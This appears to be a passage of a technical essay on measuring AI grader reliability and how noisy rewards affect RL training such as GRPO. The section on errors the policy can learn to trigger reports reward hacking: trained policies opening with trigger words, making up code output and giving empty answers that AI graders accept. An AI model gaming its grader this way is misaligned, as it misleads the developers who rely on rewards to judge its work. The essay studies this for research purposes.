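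### Separate agreement on passes and fails

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings. For pass/fail marks, the formulas are:

agreement on passes = 2 × both pass / (2 × both pass + disagreements)

agreement on fails = 2 × both fail / (2 × both fail + disagreements)

For the 1,000 drafts, agreement is 100 / 280 = 35.7% on passes and 1,540 / 1,720 = 89.5% on fails. If one reviewer passes a draft, the other will pass it only 35.7% of the time, even though the two agree on 82% of drafts overall. For the dogs' left eyes, the examiners' agreement was 94% on acceptances and 22% on rejections.

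When the graders have equal pass rates, the two figures add up to one plus kappa, so kappa for the drafts is 0.357 + 0.895 − 1 = 0.25. A developer who reports both figures keeps the information needed for an SNR and shows which mark is unreliable. The critics' best proposal is therefore compatible with the defenders' position. Like kappa, though, the two figures describe a particular batch and don't give the error rates.

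### Checking a grader on a skewed batch

Thompson and Walter advise running a reliability study in a population similar to the one in which the measurements will be used. For a reward, this means having two graders mark responses from the pool that training will use, even if most of those responses are bad. A balanced batch would give a higher kappa, but the resulting SNR would overestimate the SNR in the training pool.

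Skewed batches need to be large because so few of their responses are of the rare kind. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), some pairs of raters diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89. These values result when one rater diagnoses the disorder in one of ten patients and the other diagnoses it in none. If the second rater had diagnosed the same patient, both coefficients would have been 1.

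With 100 drafts, error rates of 10% and a base rate of 5%, a typical kappa of 0.25 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.50, so the SNR could be between 0 and 1. For a balanced batch of the same size, a typical kappa would be 0.64, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.79.

To learn the error rates, the developer needs a test batch with plenty of good and bad responses, and a trusted verdict on each response. The batch can contain equal numbers of each kind, but its responses should be as hard to judge as those in training, because graders make fewer mistakes on obviously good or bad ones.

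The developer can then estimate the base rate in the training pool:

b = (pass rate − false-positive rate) / J

With error rates of 10% and a pass rate of 14%, the estimated share of good responses is (0.14 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.10) = 5%, and the kappa formula gives an SNR of 0.34. When the pass rate is barely above the false-positive rate, a small error in the false-positive rate changes the estimate a lot. If the false-positive rate is 12% instead of 10%, then 2.6% of the responses are good and the SNR is 0.14. Having two graders mark the training pool directly avoids this problem, because the SNR can then be calculated from their kappa without estimating the error rates.

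## Why can a grader look reliable across prompts and be noisy within one?

Continuous scores, like pass/fail marks on a skewed batch, have low reliability when the responses in a pool are nearly equal in quality. Psychometricians call this range restriction. It matters for rewards because responses to one prompt often differ less in quality than responses to many prompts. A grader can therefore have high reliability on a batch that covers many prompts but low reliability in training, which compares responses to the same prompt.

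### Range restriction

If the error variance stays the same, the SNR is proportional to the true-score variance. Halving the SD of the true scores therefore cuts the SNR to a quarter.

A developer who knows the error variance from one pool can estimate the reliability in another:

reliability in the new pool = 1 − error variance / observed variance in the new pool

The insurer's error variance is 0.0225. If the scores in a new pool have a variance of 0.0325, reliability there is 1 − 0.0225 / 0.0325 = 0.31. This estimate needs only one grading per response in the new pool, but it assumes that errors are as large there as in the old one.

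Range restriction has been familiar since at least Harold Gulliksen's *Theory of Mental Tests* (1950). Zhu's simulations of an AI grader show how strong it can be. Each simulated answer had its own chance of containing any given checklist item, drawn from a range centred on 50%. With a range of zero width, every answer had the same chance, so any differences between the answers' totals were luck. With a width of 0.8, the chances ran from 10% to 90%. The table gives the average KR-20, the coefficient for how consistently the checklist items rank the answers:

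| Width of the range | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The 4.72% column uses the error rate that Zhu measured for Claude Haiku 4.5. A grader with a 10% error rate gets 0.45 on one set of answers, while a grader with twice that error rate gets 0.46 on a more varied set.

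Zhu therefore proposes also calculating the coefficient from gold labels, which are verdicts known to be correct. This gives the value an error-free grader would get on the same answers. For the real answers, that value nearly matched Haiku's 0.52. If Haiku's errors had fallen at random instead of clustering, its KR-20 would have been about 0.47. The answers covered only 13 questions, so the data can't rule out a difference of 0.07 in either direction. Even so, readers shouldn't take 0.52 as this grader's reliability.

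The check doesn't apply directly to kappa, the ICC or alpha between graders, because two error-free graders always agree, so their coefficient is 1 in any pool with some variation. For these coefficients, gold labels are more useful for measuring how much the correct scores vary, which lets the developer compare the test batch with the training pool.

Zhu recommends four lines for any report on a grader's reliability. The first describes the test set, including the standard deviation of the correct scores, and the second gives every coefficient next to its value on gold labels. The third covers the dependability index, a coefficient for decisions at a pass mark, which a report should not present as an accuracy. At a pass mark of five items, the index was 0.60, but Haiku made the correct decision on 92.8% of the answers.

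The last line gives how often the grader accepts absent items and rejects present ones, overall and for each checklist item. Only these rates describe the grader itself. They can also show where to improve the rubric. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a fixed reliability threshold of 0.7 instead. They think a lower value suggests that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". They had seven AI models rate responses under four slightly different wordings, and estimated each response's underlying quality from the ratings. On one set of chatbot conversations, all seven models had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 for whether a reply was understandable, but mostly between 0.70 and 0.87 for the other four criteria.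 Zhu objects that this kind of reliability depends on how much the rated samples vary. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even a good grader would have had a low reliability on that criterion.

### Between-prompt and within-prompt variance

A response's true score has two parts: the average true score of all responses to its prompt, and the response's distance from that average. The average may be high because the prompt is easy, or because the grader likes the subject. The two parts are uncorrelated, so:

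true-score variance = between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance

Suppose the between-prompt variance is 0.80, the within-prompt variance is 0.20 and the error variance is 0.25. Then:

pooled reliability = (0.80 + 0.20) / (0.80 + 0.20 + 0.25) = 0.80

The pooled SNR is 4. Responses to the same prompt all share the same prompt average, so only the within-prompt variance can distinguish them:

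within-prompt reliability = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.25) = 0.44

The within-prompt SNR is only 0.8. Best-of-n selection and group-relative advantages use nothing but differences within a prompt, so this is the SNR that applies to them. There is a shortcut for the conversion:

within-prompt SNR = pooled SNR × within-prompt share of the true-score variance

The same pooled reliability of 0.80 can therefore correspond to very different rewards:

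| Within-prompt share of true-score variance | Within-prompt SNR | Within-prompt reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.17 |

The shortcut assumes that errors on responses to the same prompt are unrelated. Suppose the grader sometimes misreads a prompt and marks down every response to it, but wouldn't do so in another grading. Such mistakes cancel when responses to the same prompt are compared, because they lower all the scores equally. If they make up 0.20 of the error variance of 0.25, only 0.05 remains within a prompt. With a true variance of 0.20 within a prompt, the reliability there is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80, the same as the pooled figure.

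To measure within-prompt reliability directly, a developer needs at least two responses per prompt and two gradings of each response. Within each grading, the developer subtracts each prompt's mean score from the scores of its responses, then correlates the two sets of differences. The insurer can't do this with only one draft per appeal. With 50 appeals and four drafts for each, a correlation of 0.44 would have a 95% interval from about 0.30 to 0.56, or an SNR between about 0.4 and 1.3.

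The share of variance that comes from differences between prompts varies widely between data sets and graders. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, compared human ratings with the scores of reward models, which are AI models trained to score responses. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, this share was 34 to 64% for six reward models, 46% and 50% for two Claude models acting as graders, and close to zero for the human ratings. A pooled coefficient would therefore be a fair guide to comparisons within a prompt for the human ratings, but could be much too high for the AI graders.

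One possible cause is that many reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a training objective that depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to every score for one prompt wouldn't change that difference, so training doesn't constrain the general level of each prompt's scores. A reward model reproduces these levels whenever it scores the responses again, and a pooled coefficient counts them as signal. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the six models had learned from individual ratings and their shares fell in the same range.

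Differences between prompts are useful for some purposes, such as filtering a data set by keeping the 30% of responses with the highest scores, whatever their prompts. Pooled reliability is the more relevant figure for this kind of filtering. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried it with the six reward models, with and without subtracting each prompt's average score, calculated from separately generated responses. The subtraction changed no ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

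### Best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg used GPT-5 to score four responses from 0 to 100 for each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The scores had a moderate overall correlation of 0.47 with the data set's reference labels, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. Picking the response with the highest score captured 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved over a random choice. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

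Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, differences within prompts therefore contributed only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06 to the overall correlation of 0.47. The rest arose because responses to some prompts had higher GPT-5 scores and higher reference labels than responses to others.

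These correlations are with an outside standard, so they measure validity and can't be converted into an SNR in the usual way. GPT-5 might have given almost the same scores in a second grading and still scored the wrong responses higher.

Landesberg repeated the test with five other graders, all of them now old, on 500 of the prompts:

| Grader | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
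|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

With normally distributed scores, the share of the possible gain should equal the within-prompt correlation. The two are within six percentage points of each other for all five graders. Landesberg also rescaled the graders' scores to match the reference labels without changing their order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but had almost no effect on selection.

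Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 scores and gave the same score to 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, while only 16.1% of pairs tied on the reference labels. Twenty levels would be enough if a grader used them evenly. In Landesberg's simulation, replacing a continuous scale with 20 levels reduced the share of the possible gain achieved only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The concentration of GPT-5's scores on a few values therefore probably did more harm than the number of levels.

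Asking GPT-5 directly which of two responses was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs and raised the share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. About 500 of these pairs included a deliberately bad response, which made the task easier for both methods. But among 3,662 pairs that had tied on GPT-5's scores and differed on the reference labels, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores didn't reflect.

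The advantage didn't extend to choosing among four responses by comparing every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 prompts, this captured 12.3% of the possible gain, compared with 26.2% for single scores. With GPT-5, on 40 prompts, it captured 68.6%, compared with 79.8% for single scores. These samples are small, and GPT-5's single scores did far better here than the 21.0% in the main test, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

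The responses in the main test were probably more varied than those in a training group, which normally come from one model. Of the four responses to each prompt, two came from the same model with the same instructions, a third from that model with different instructions, and the fourth from a larger model. Variety can raise a grader's results considerably. When Landesberg included a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain rose to 67.2%, even though GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing the original four.

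In a pilot with four responses from one model to each of 24 prompts, the overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and the gain was only 2.2% of what was possible. That is too few prompts for a firm estimate. Landesberg also didn't train a model on any of these scores, and presents the implications for training as an analogy.

### Fifty gradings of the same answers

The two graders in *The Coin Flip Judge?* scored two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per answer. Differences between questions made up 55.3% of the variance in the scores, and differences between repeated gradings made up 44.7%. Dividing the first share by the second gives an SNR of 1.2.

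The study treats the between-question variance as real differences in quality between responses. Some of it may be, but the questions ranged from mathematics to role play, and a grader may give higher scores on some kinds of question regardless of quality.

Group-relative training would instead use the difference in score between the two answers to each question, which averaged only 0.19 points for one grader and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale. A single score had an error SD of about 0.60, so the difference between two such scores had an error SD of √2 × 0.60 = 0.85. With normal errors, grading each answer once would rank the two correctly 59% of the time if the true gap were 0.19, and 66% if it were 0.36.

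If the gaps are roughly normally distributed around zero and both graders have the same error SD, the within-question SNRs are only about 0.06 and 0.26. The SNR is probably higher in many training runs, because the study deliberately paired answers of similar quality. Both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10.

When the graders had to choose the better answer, on average only 13.6% of repeated verdicts went against the majority for that question. The study concludes that forced choices can produce a winner where there is little real difference. Landesberg's pairwise results suggest another explanation, that a direct comparison can pick up differences that the scores miss. The 29 questions had no reference labels, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

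### How training changes the pool

A within-prompt reliability measured before training can go out of date because the responses change. The model in training, called the policy, learns to write what the grader rewards, and its responses to a prompt tend to become more alike. Suppose this halves the within-prompt SD in the example with a pooled reliability of 0.80. The within-prompt variance then falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and the SNR from 0.8 to 0.2. The pooled reliability falls only to 0.85 / 1.10 = 0.77, so a developer who monitored only that figure would see little sign of the drop in SNR.

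*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports that when AI agents were trained to operate phone apps, the share of prompt groups with equal or nearly equal rewards tended to increase as the policy became more predictable. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a similar problem with fixed rubrics, which can't distinguish between responses that already meet their criteria. It therefore recommends watching for shrinking reward spread within groups, even when the average reward is high, and its method updates the rubric along with the policy.

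For pass/fail rewards, Bay and Yearick give a formula for the share of groups in which all the rewards are equal. If each of G responses passes with probability p:

share of groups with equal rewards = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With groups of eight, this share is 0.8% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90% and 66% at 95%.

An imperfect grader can make a group of responses of equal quality look more informative than it is. Suppose all eight responses in a group are good, and the grader wrongly fails 10% of good responses. At least one response will fail in 57% of such groups, and the resulting differences in reward come entirely from grader error.

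A reward can remain accurate on average while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared the reward with an answer key on all 25,600 responses from each training run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, but some groups gave the policy almost no usable signal. The policy was small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and longer runs could change the responses more.

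*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) likewise measured accuracy separately on the policy's own responses and on other responses. It found that a policy learned less from a perfectly accurate reward model than from less accurate ones if the accurate model's scores for the policy's responses barely differed.

One possible remedy is to have the grader compare all the responses to a prompt. In *AffectOmni* (2026), the grader sees the whole group at once and must give differentiated scores. This may help when scores given separately cluster, but it also forces the grader to find differences between equally good responses. Landesberg's mixed results with pairwise comparisons are another reason to test such a method on the responses that training will use.

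The most direct way to keep a reliability figure current is to periodically sample the policy's latest responses during training and grade each one twice. Between these checks, a developer can estimate reliability by applying the range-restriction formula to the rewards the run already records. In the example, the observed within-prompt variance falls from 0.45 to 0.30. With an error variance of 0.25, the estimated reliability is 1 − 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.17. This estimate will be wrong if the size of the errors has also changed, as it may when most responses get close to full marks.

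## What does a noisy reward do to a training update?

Independent errors in a numerical reward leave the average training update unchanged but make each single update less precise. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, every response contributes to the update as follows:

contribution = (reward − average reward for the prompt) × direction

The direction is the change in the model's parameters that raises the log-probability of that response fastest. (It is called the score function, which is unrelated to the grader's scores.) An error in the reward adds error × direction to the contribution. If the error averages zero for every response, the added term averages zero too. The expected update is then the one that true scores would give, including the effect of any fixed preference the grader has, such as for long drafts.

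The variance of the update does rise. If the size of the direction is unrelated to reward, the variance is nearly proportional to the variance of the rewards within the prompt, so:

variance with noisy rewards / variance with true scores ≈ 1 / within-prompt reliability

In the previous section's example, the true variance within a prompt was 0.20 and the error variance was 0.25, so the reliability was 0.44. The update has 2.25 times the variance it would have with true scores, so the developer needs 2.25 times as many responses to make it equally precise. This factor is lower if the responses with extreme true scores also have the largest directions.

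### More gradings or more responses?

A developer with a fixed budget of gradings can grade many responses once or fewer responses several times. With m gradings each, the averaged reward has a variance of true variance + error variance / m, but the budget covers only budget / m responses. The variance of the update is therefore proportional to:

(m × true variance + error variance) / budget

This grows with m, the number of gradings per response. In the example, it is 0.45 / budget with one grading per response and 1.05 / budget with four, which is 2.3 times as much. As in best-of-n selection, it is better to grade more responses once each than fewer responses several times.

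Grading each response more than once can be worthwhile if responses are expensive. If generating a response and training on it costs c times as much as one grading, the best number of gradings per response for a fixed budget is √(c / SNR), using the within-prompt SNR. With an SNR of 0.8 and c = 5, this is 2.5, and three gradings per response would cut the variance by 16% compared with one. At the same SNR, one grading is best if a response costs no more than a grading.

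Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on scores from 1 to 10 given by a larger AI model. They first had the larger model score eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, grading each response 16 times. The median Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.614. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two gradings, or a within-prompt SNR of roughly 1.4, counting only variation between reruns as noise. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a W of at least 0.9. But GRPO with a single grading per response still produced a model with a 57% win rate against its untrained version.

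They also tried 1, 8, 16 and 32 gradings per response with MaxRL, a method that divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. They used the most common score as the reward. The win rate rose from 53.2% with one grading to 54.6% with 16, then dipped slightly with 32. That gain is small for sixteen times the grading, though the study didn't test using the same budget for more responses.

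ODRPO splits a ten-point score into a series of pass/fail marks ("at least 2", "at least 3" and so on), computes an advantage for each, and takes their weighted sum. Its best version's average over three benchmarks was 2.5% higher than GRPO's and 3.3% higher than MaxRL's. Patel and colleagues attribute the gains to confining the grader's noise. But the gap was at least as wide with 32 gradings as with one. Extra gradings remove noise, so they should have narrowed the gap if confining noise were the main reason for it. The method may help mostly for other reasons, such as the weight it gives to high scores.

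### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides by the standard deviation (SD) of the observed rewards, which error inflates. In a large group, the expected update therefore shrinks, compared with training on true scores, by the factor:

true-score SD / observed SD = √(within-prompt reliability)

At a reliability of 0.44, the factor is 0.67. The random part of the update stays about the same size, because the division gives the advantages an SD of 1. Without the division, the average update keeps its size and the random part grows. The signal-to-noise ratio falls by the same amount either way. Even without the division, the average update may shrink, because optimisers such as AdamW divide by the recent typical size of the gradient, which noise also increases.

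Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards does the most harm when a prompt's responses are equally good, because the rewards then differ only through grader error, and GRPO scales that error up to advantages of normal size.

A useful check on any one response is whether its advantage has the right sign. For a response whose true score is one SD from the group mean, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive this probability under normal errors:

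chance of the right sign = Φ(√(SNR / (1 − 1/G)))

Here G is the group size and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. In groups of eight, the chance is 98% at an SNR of 4, 83% at 0.8 and 68% at 0.2.

### Pass/fail rewards and the sign of J

Errors in pass/fail marks can't average zero around the truth, because a grader can only get a good response wrong by failing it and a bad one wrong by passing it. Instead, they shrink the difference in average reward between good and bad responses from 1 to Youden's J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show what this means for GRPO:

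average advantage of good responses − average advantage of bad ones = J / SD of the observed rewards

If J is positive, training makes good responses more likely. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if J is negative, it favours bad responses. In the paper's mathematical model, any positive J eventually takes the policy to the same place as a perfect grader would, and noise changes only how fast it gets there.

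To find how much slower learning is, we can compare the gap with that of an error-free grader:

gap with errors / gap without errors = J × SD without errors / SD with errors = √(within-prompt kappa)

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that the expected gradient shrinks by the middle expression. The last step follows from the base-rate formula for kappa, with the policy's success rate on the prompt as the base rate. It is the same square-root law as for numerical rewards, because kappa is the reliability of pass/fail marks. With both error rates at 10%:

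| Success rate on the prompt | Kappa | Factor with SD division | Factor without it (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.80 |

Rad and colleagues estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect grader. Their estimate leaves out the change in the reward's SD. If both error rates are 25%, the estimate is right for a prompt with a 50% success rate, but for a prompt with a 5% success rate, learning is about four times slower than with a perfect grader.

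### Where the square-root law can fail

The law is derived by assuming that groups are large, errors are independent, and error rates depend only on whether a response is good.

Real groups are often small. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a good response to a hard prompt gets too small an advantage in a small group, even with a perfect grader. At a 5% success rate, its average advantage is 2.3 in groups of eight, compared with 4.4 in a very large group. This bias is weaker when rewards are noisy, so error rates of 10% shrink the advantage gap between good and bad responses to 0.72 of its clean value in groups of eight, compared with 0.50 in a very large group. But the errors also raise the share of groups that produce any update from 34% to 70%. This adds randomness, and the signal still falls by half relative to that randomness.

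Errors within a group may also be correlated. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, consider the extreme case where a grader reverses all the rewards in a group together with probability p. This changes the sign of every advantage, so the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At p = 10% the factor is 0.80 at any success rate, a smaller reduction than the square-root law gives for independent errors.

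Their experimental results are consistent with this. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. The best validation score averaged 0.900 with correct rewards and 0.891 when they reversed 10% of groups. It averaged 0.864 when they reversed the results of 10% of individual responses, though that figure comes from only two runs.

The assumption about error rates is least safe with AI graders. Zheng and colleagues reworded each of 60 travel plans in 55 ways without changing the content. Gemini 3 Flash gave an unchanged plan the same score every time. But for high-quality plans that had to suit eight people, its scores for different wordings of the same plan had a variance of 1.46 on a ten-point scale. Grading the same text again would never reveal these errors, and a policy can learn to write the wording that scores best.

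### The Python experiment in "Rate or Fate?"

Rad and colleagues tested their theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They used unit tests to get the correct marks, then flipped marks at random, independently for each response. They trained the model using GRPO with groups of eight and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

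| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training | Change in points | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.52 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 | −0.07 |

The last column shows the result of the square-root law for a prompt with a 12.8% success rate, with a minus sign where J is negative. As the theory predicts, accuracy rose when J was clearly positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative.

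The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine the speed. False positives did more damage than false negatives. The square-root law explains this, because most responses were bad and a high false-positive rate therefore produced many more errors. Rad and colleagues instead cite their result on the last stage of training, but that result implies the opposite, because in their model the remaining bad responses disappear faster when there are no false negatives.

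The predicted speeds are rough. The law gives the second and third rows the same speed, although the gains were 5.8 and 3.2 points. This may be partly because success rates differ between prompts. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, the law predicts 0.70 and 0.42 for these rows, close to the observed 73% and 40% of the clean gain. But it also predicts 0.42 for the fourth row, where the model made only 23% of the gain. The collapse at J = −0.1 was also far faster than predicted. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses grew too long and received a reward of zero when the system cut them off, which would have lowered the effective J further.

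### Does noise change where training ends?

The Python runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they can't show whether the noisy ones would have caught up. Other experiments give mixed answers.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums with decimals for 500 steps. Random false positives or false negatives at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning, and the models finished about as well as with clean training. Plesner and colleagues found average losses of less than one point when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and of two points at 30%. Their 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is possible.

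Many training runs include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model. The policy settles where the reward's push away from that model balances the penalty's pull back toward it. Noise weakens the push, so the policy settles closer to the starting model, and more training doesn't move it farther away. Rad et al. and El Mansouri et al. both derive this result.

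The experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* used such a penalty and found large losses in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% with correct rewards. It reached 69.4% with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, and only 48.4% with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives. These runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the SD.

El Mansouri and colleagues then corrected the rewards by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by J. With error rates of 30% and 40%, this raised accuracy from 62.2% to 68.3%, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to noise. In Dr. GRPO, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J and adds no information about which responses are good, so about half of the loss must have come from the noise shrinking the advantages. For Llama-3.2-1B, the corrected runs even outperformed the clean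 one, 71.0% to 65.7% at the lower error rates. The researchers suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that the clean run would also have done better with larger advantages.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy under a KL penalty or a fixed training budget. How much accuracy falls depends heavily on the model. In one experiment the review describes, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

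Results with Qwen models need particular care because a noisy reward can look better than it is when a Qwen model improves on an old benchmark. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Completely random rewards have raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the reason, and the gains largely vanished on newer problems.

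Wrong reference answers are more harmful than random flips because the error is the same every time the question comes up. If the reference answer to a question is wrong, the grader marks every correct response wrong, so the false-negative rate on that question is 100%. J is then zero or negative for that question, even if it is well above zero over the whole data set. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested this with answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had got wrong. An earlier study had used the same answers and reported little harm, but about 16% of them turned out to be correct.

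With those removed, training entirely on wrong answers left accuracy 8 to 10 points below clean training. When half the answers were wrong, none of five improved training algorithms did clearly better than plain GRPO. Zhu and Kang also corrected 372 of 600 human-annotated examples of turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the original versions were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

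### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The most damaging errors are false positives that the policy can cause. Egashira and colleagues built graders that gave full reward to any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a correct grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

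The outcome depended largely on how often the untrained policy produced the trigger and whether responses containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Common triggers associated with worse responses led to collapse, while common triggers associated with better responses led to a plateau. Rare triggers associated with worse responses usually faded away.

A grader's error rate before training was a poor predictor of how good the trained model would be. One grader accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept such errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start but produced a worse model. False negatives did less harm, even in extreme cases. A grader that rejected every answer in English delayed learning until Qwen started answering in Chinese.

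AI graders have such weaknesses even when nobody builds them in. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty responses, which the AI grader accepted. In another, researchers built eight biases into graders, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps. Rubrics don't prevent the problem. When a weak grader scored medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training.

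Plesner and colleagues saw a similar pattern when AI models replaced the unit tests. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy's validation score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the grader kept rising. Each grader was used in only one run, and the graders differed in more than their error rates.

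Occasional correct rewards can limit the damage. In the arithmetic experiments, when a correct grader was used on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required a correct grader on every second step, and in most cases the policy still kept producing the trigger. It had learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the flawed grader passed nearly everything and almost all the useful signal came from the correct grader.

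## What does agreement miss when graders share errors or hold different standards?

An agreement coefficient treats whatever the graders have in common as signal and everything else as noise. It therefore counts a mistake they all make as signal, and disagreement caused by their different standards as noise.

### Shared error in the variance model

The true score includes any error that all the graders make, so we can split it in two:

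observed reward = quality + shared error + own error

Suppose a grader's score is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: quality, meaning whatever the developer wants to reward (variance 0.40), error that graders share (0.30), and error specific to each grader (0.30). Two graders' scores for the same response have quality and shared error in common, so the ICC is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 and the apparent SNR is 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.3. But the ratio of quality variance to all error variance is only 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67.

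Averaging reduces only the graders' own errors:

| Graders averaged | ICC of the average | Apparent SNR | Quality / all error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 23 | 1.21 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Infinite | 1.33 |

Judging by the ICC, ten graders should achieve √0.96, or 98%, of the possible gain from best-of-n selection. They actually achieve √(0.40 / 0.73), or 74%, of the possible gain in quality. About 41% of the winner's lead in score is shared error.

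Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal this problem without further assumptions. If we relabel a shared bonus for long drafts as part of quality, every score stays the same. A panel with a quality variance of 0.70 and no shared error would therefore produce the same data as the panel above. Shared errors do harm only when they differ between responses to the same prompt.

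### How much error do AI graders share?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label pairs of sentences, for example as contradicting each other or not. The reference label was the majority vote of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent graders that would reduce error as much as k correlated ones is:

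effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × error correlation)

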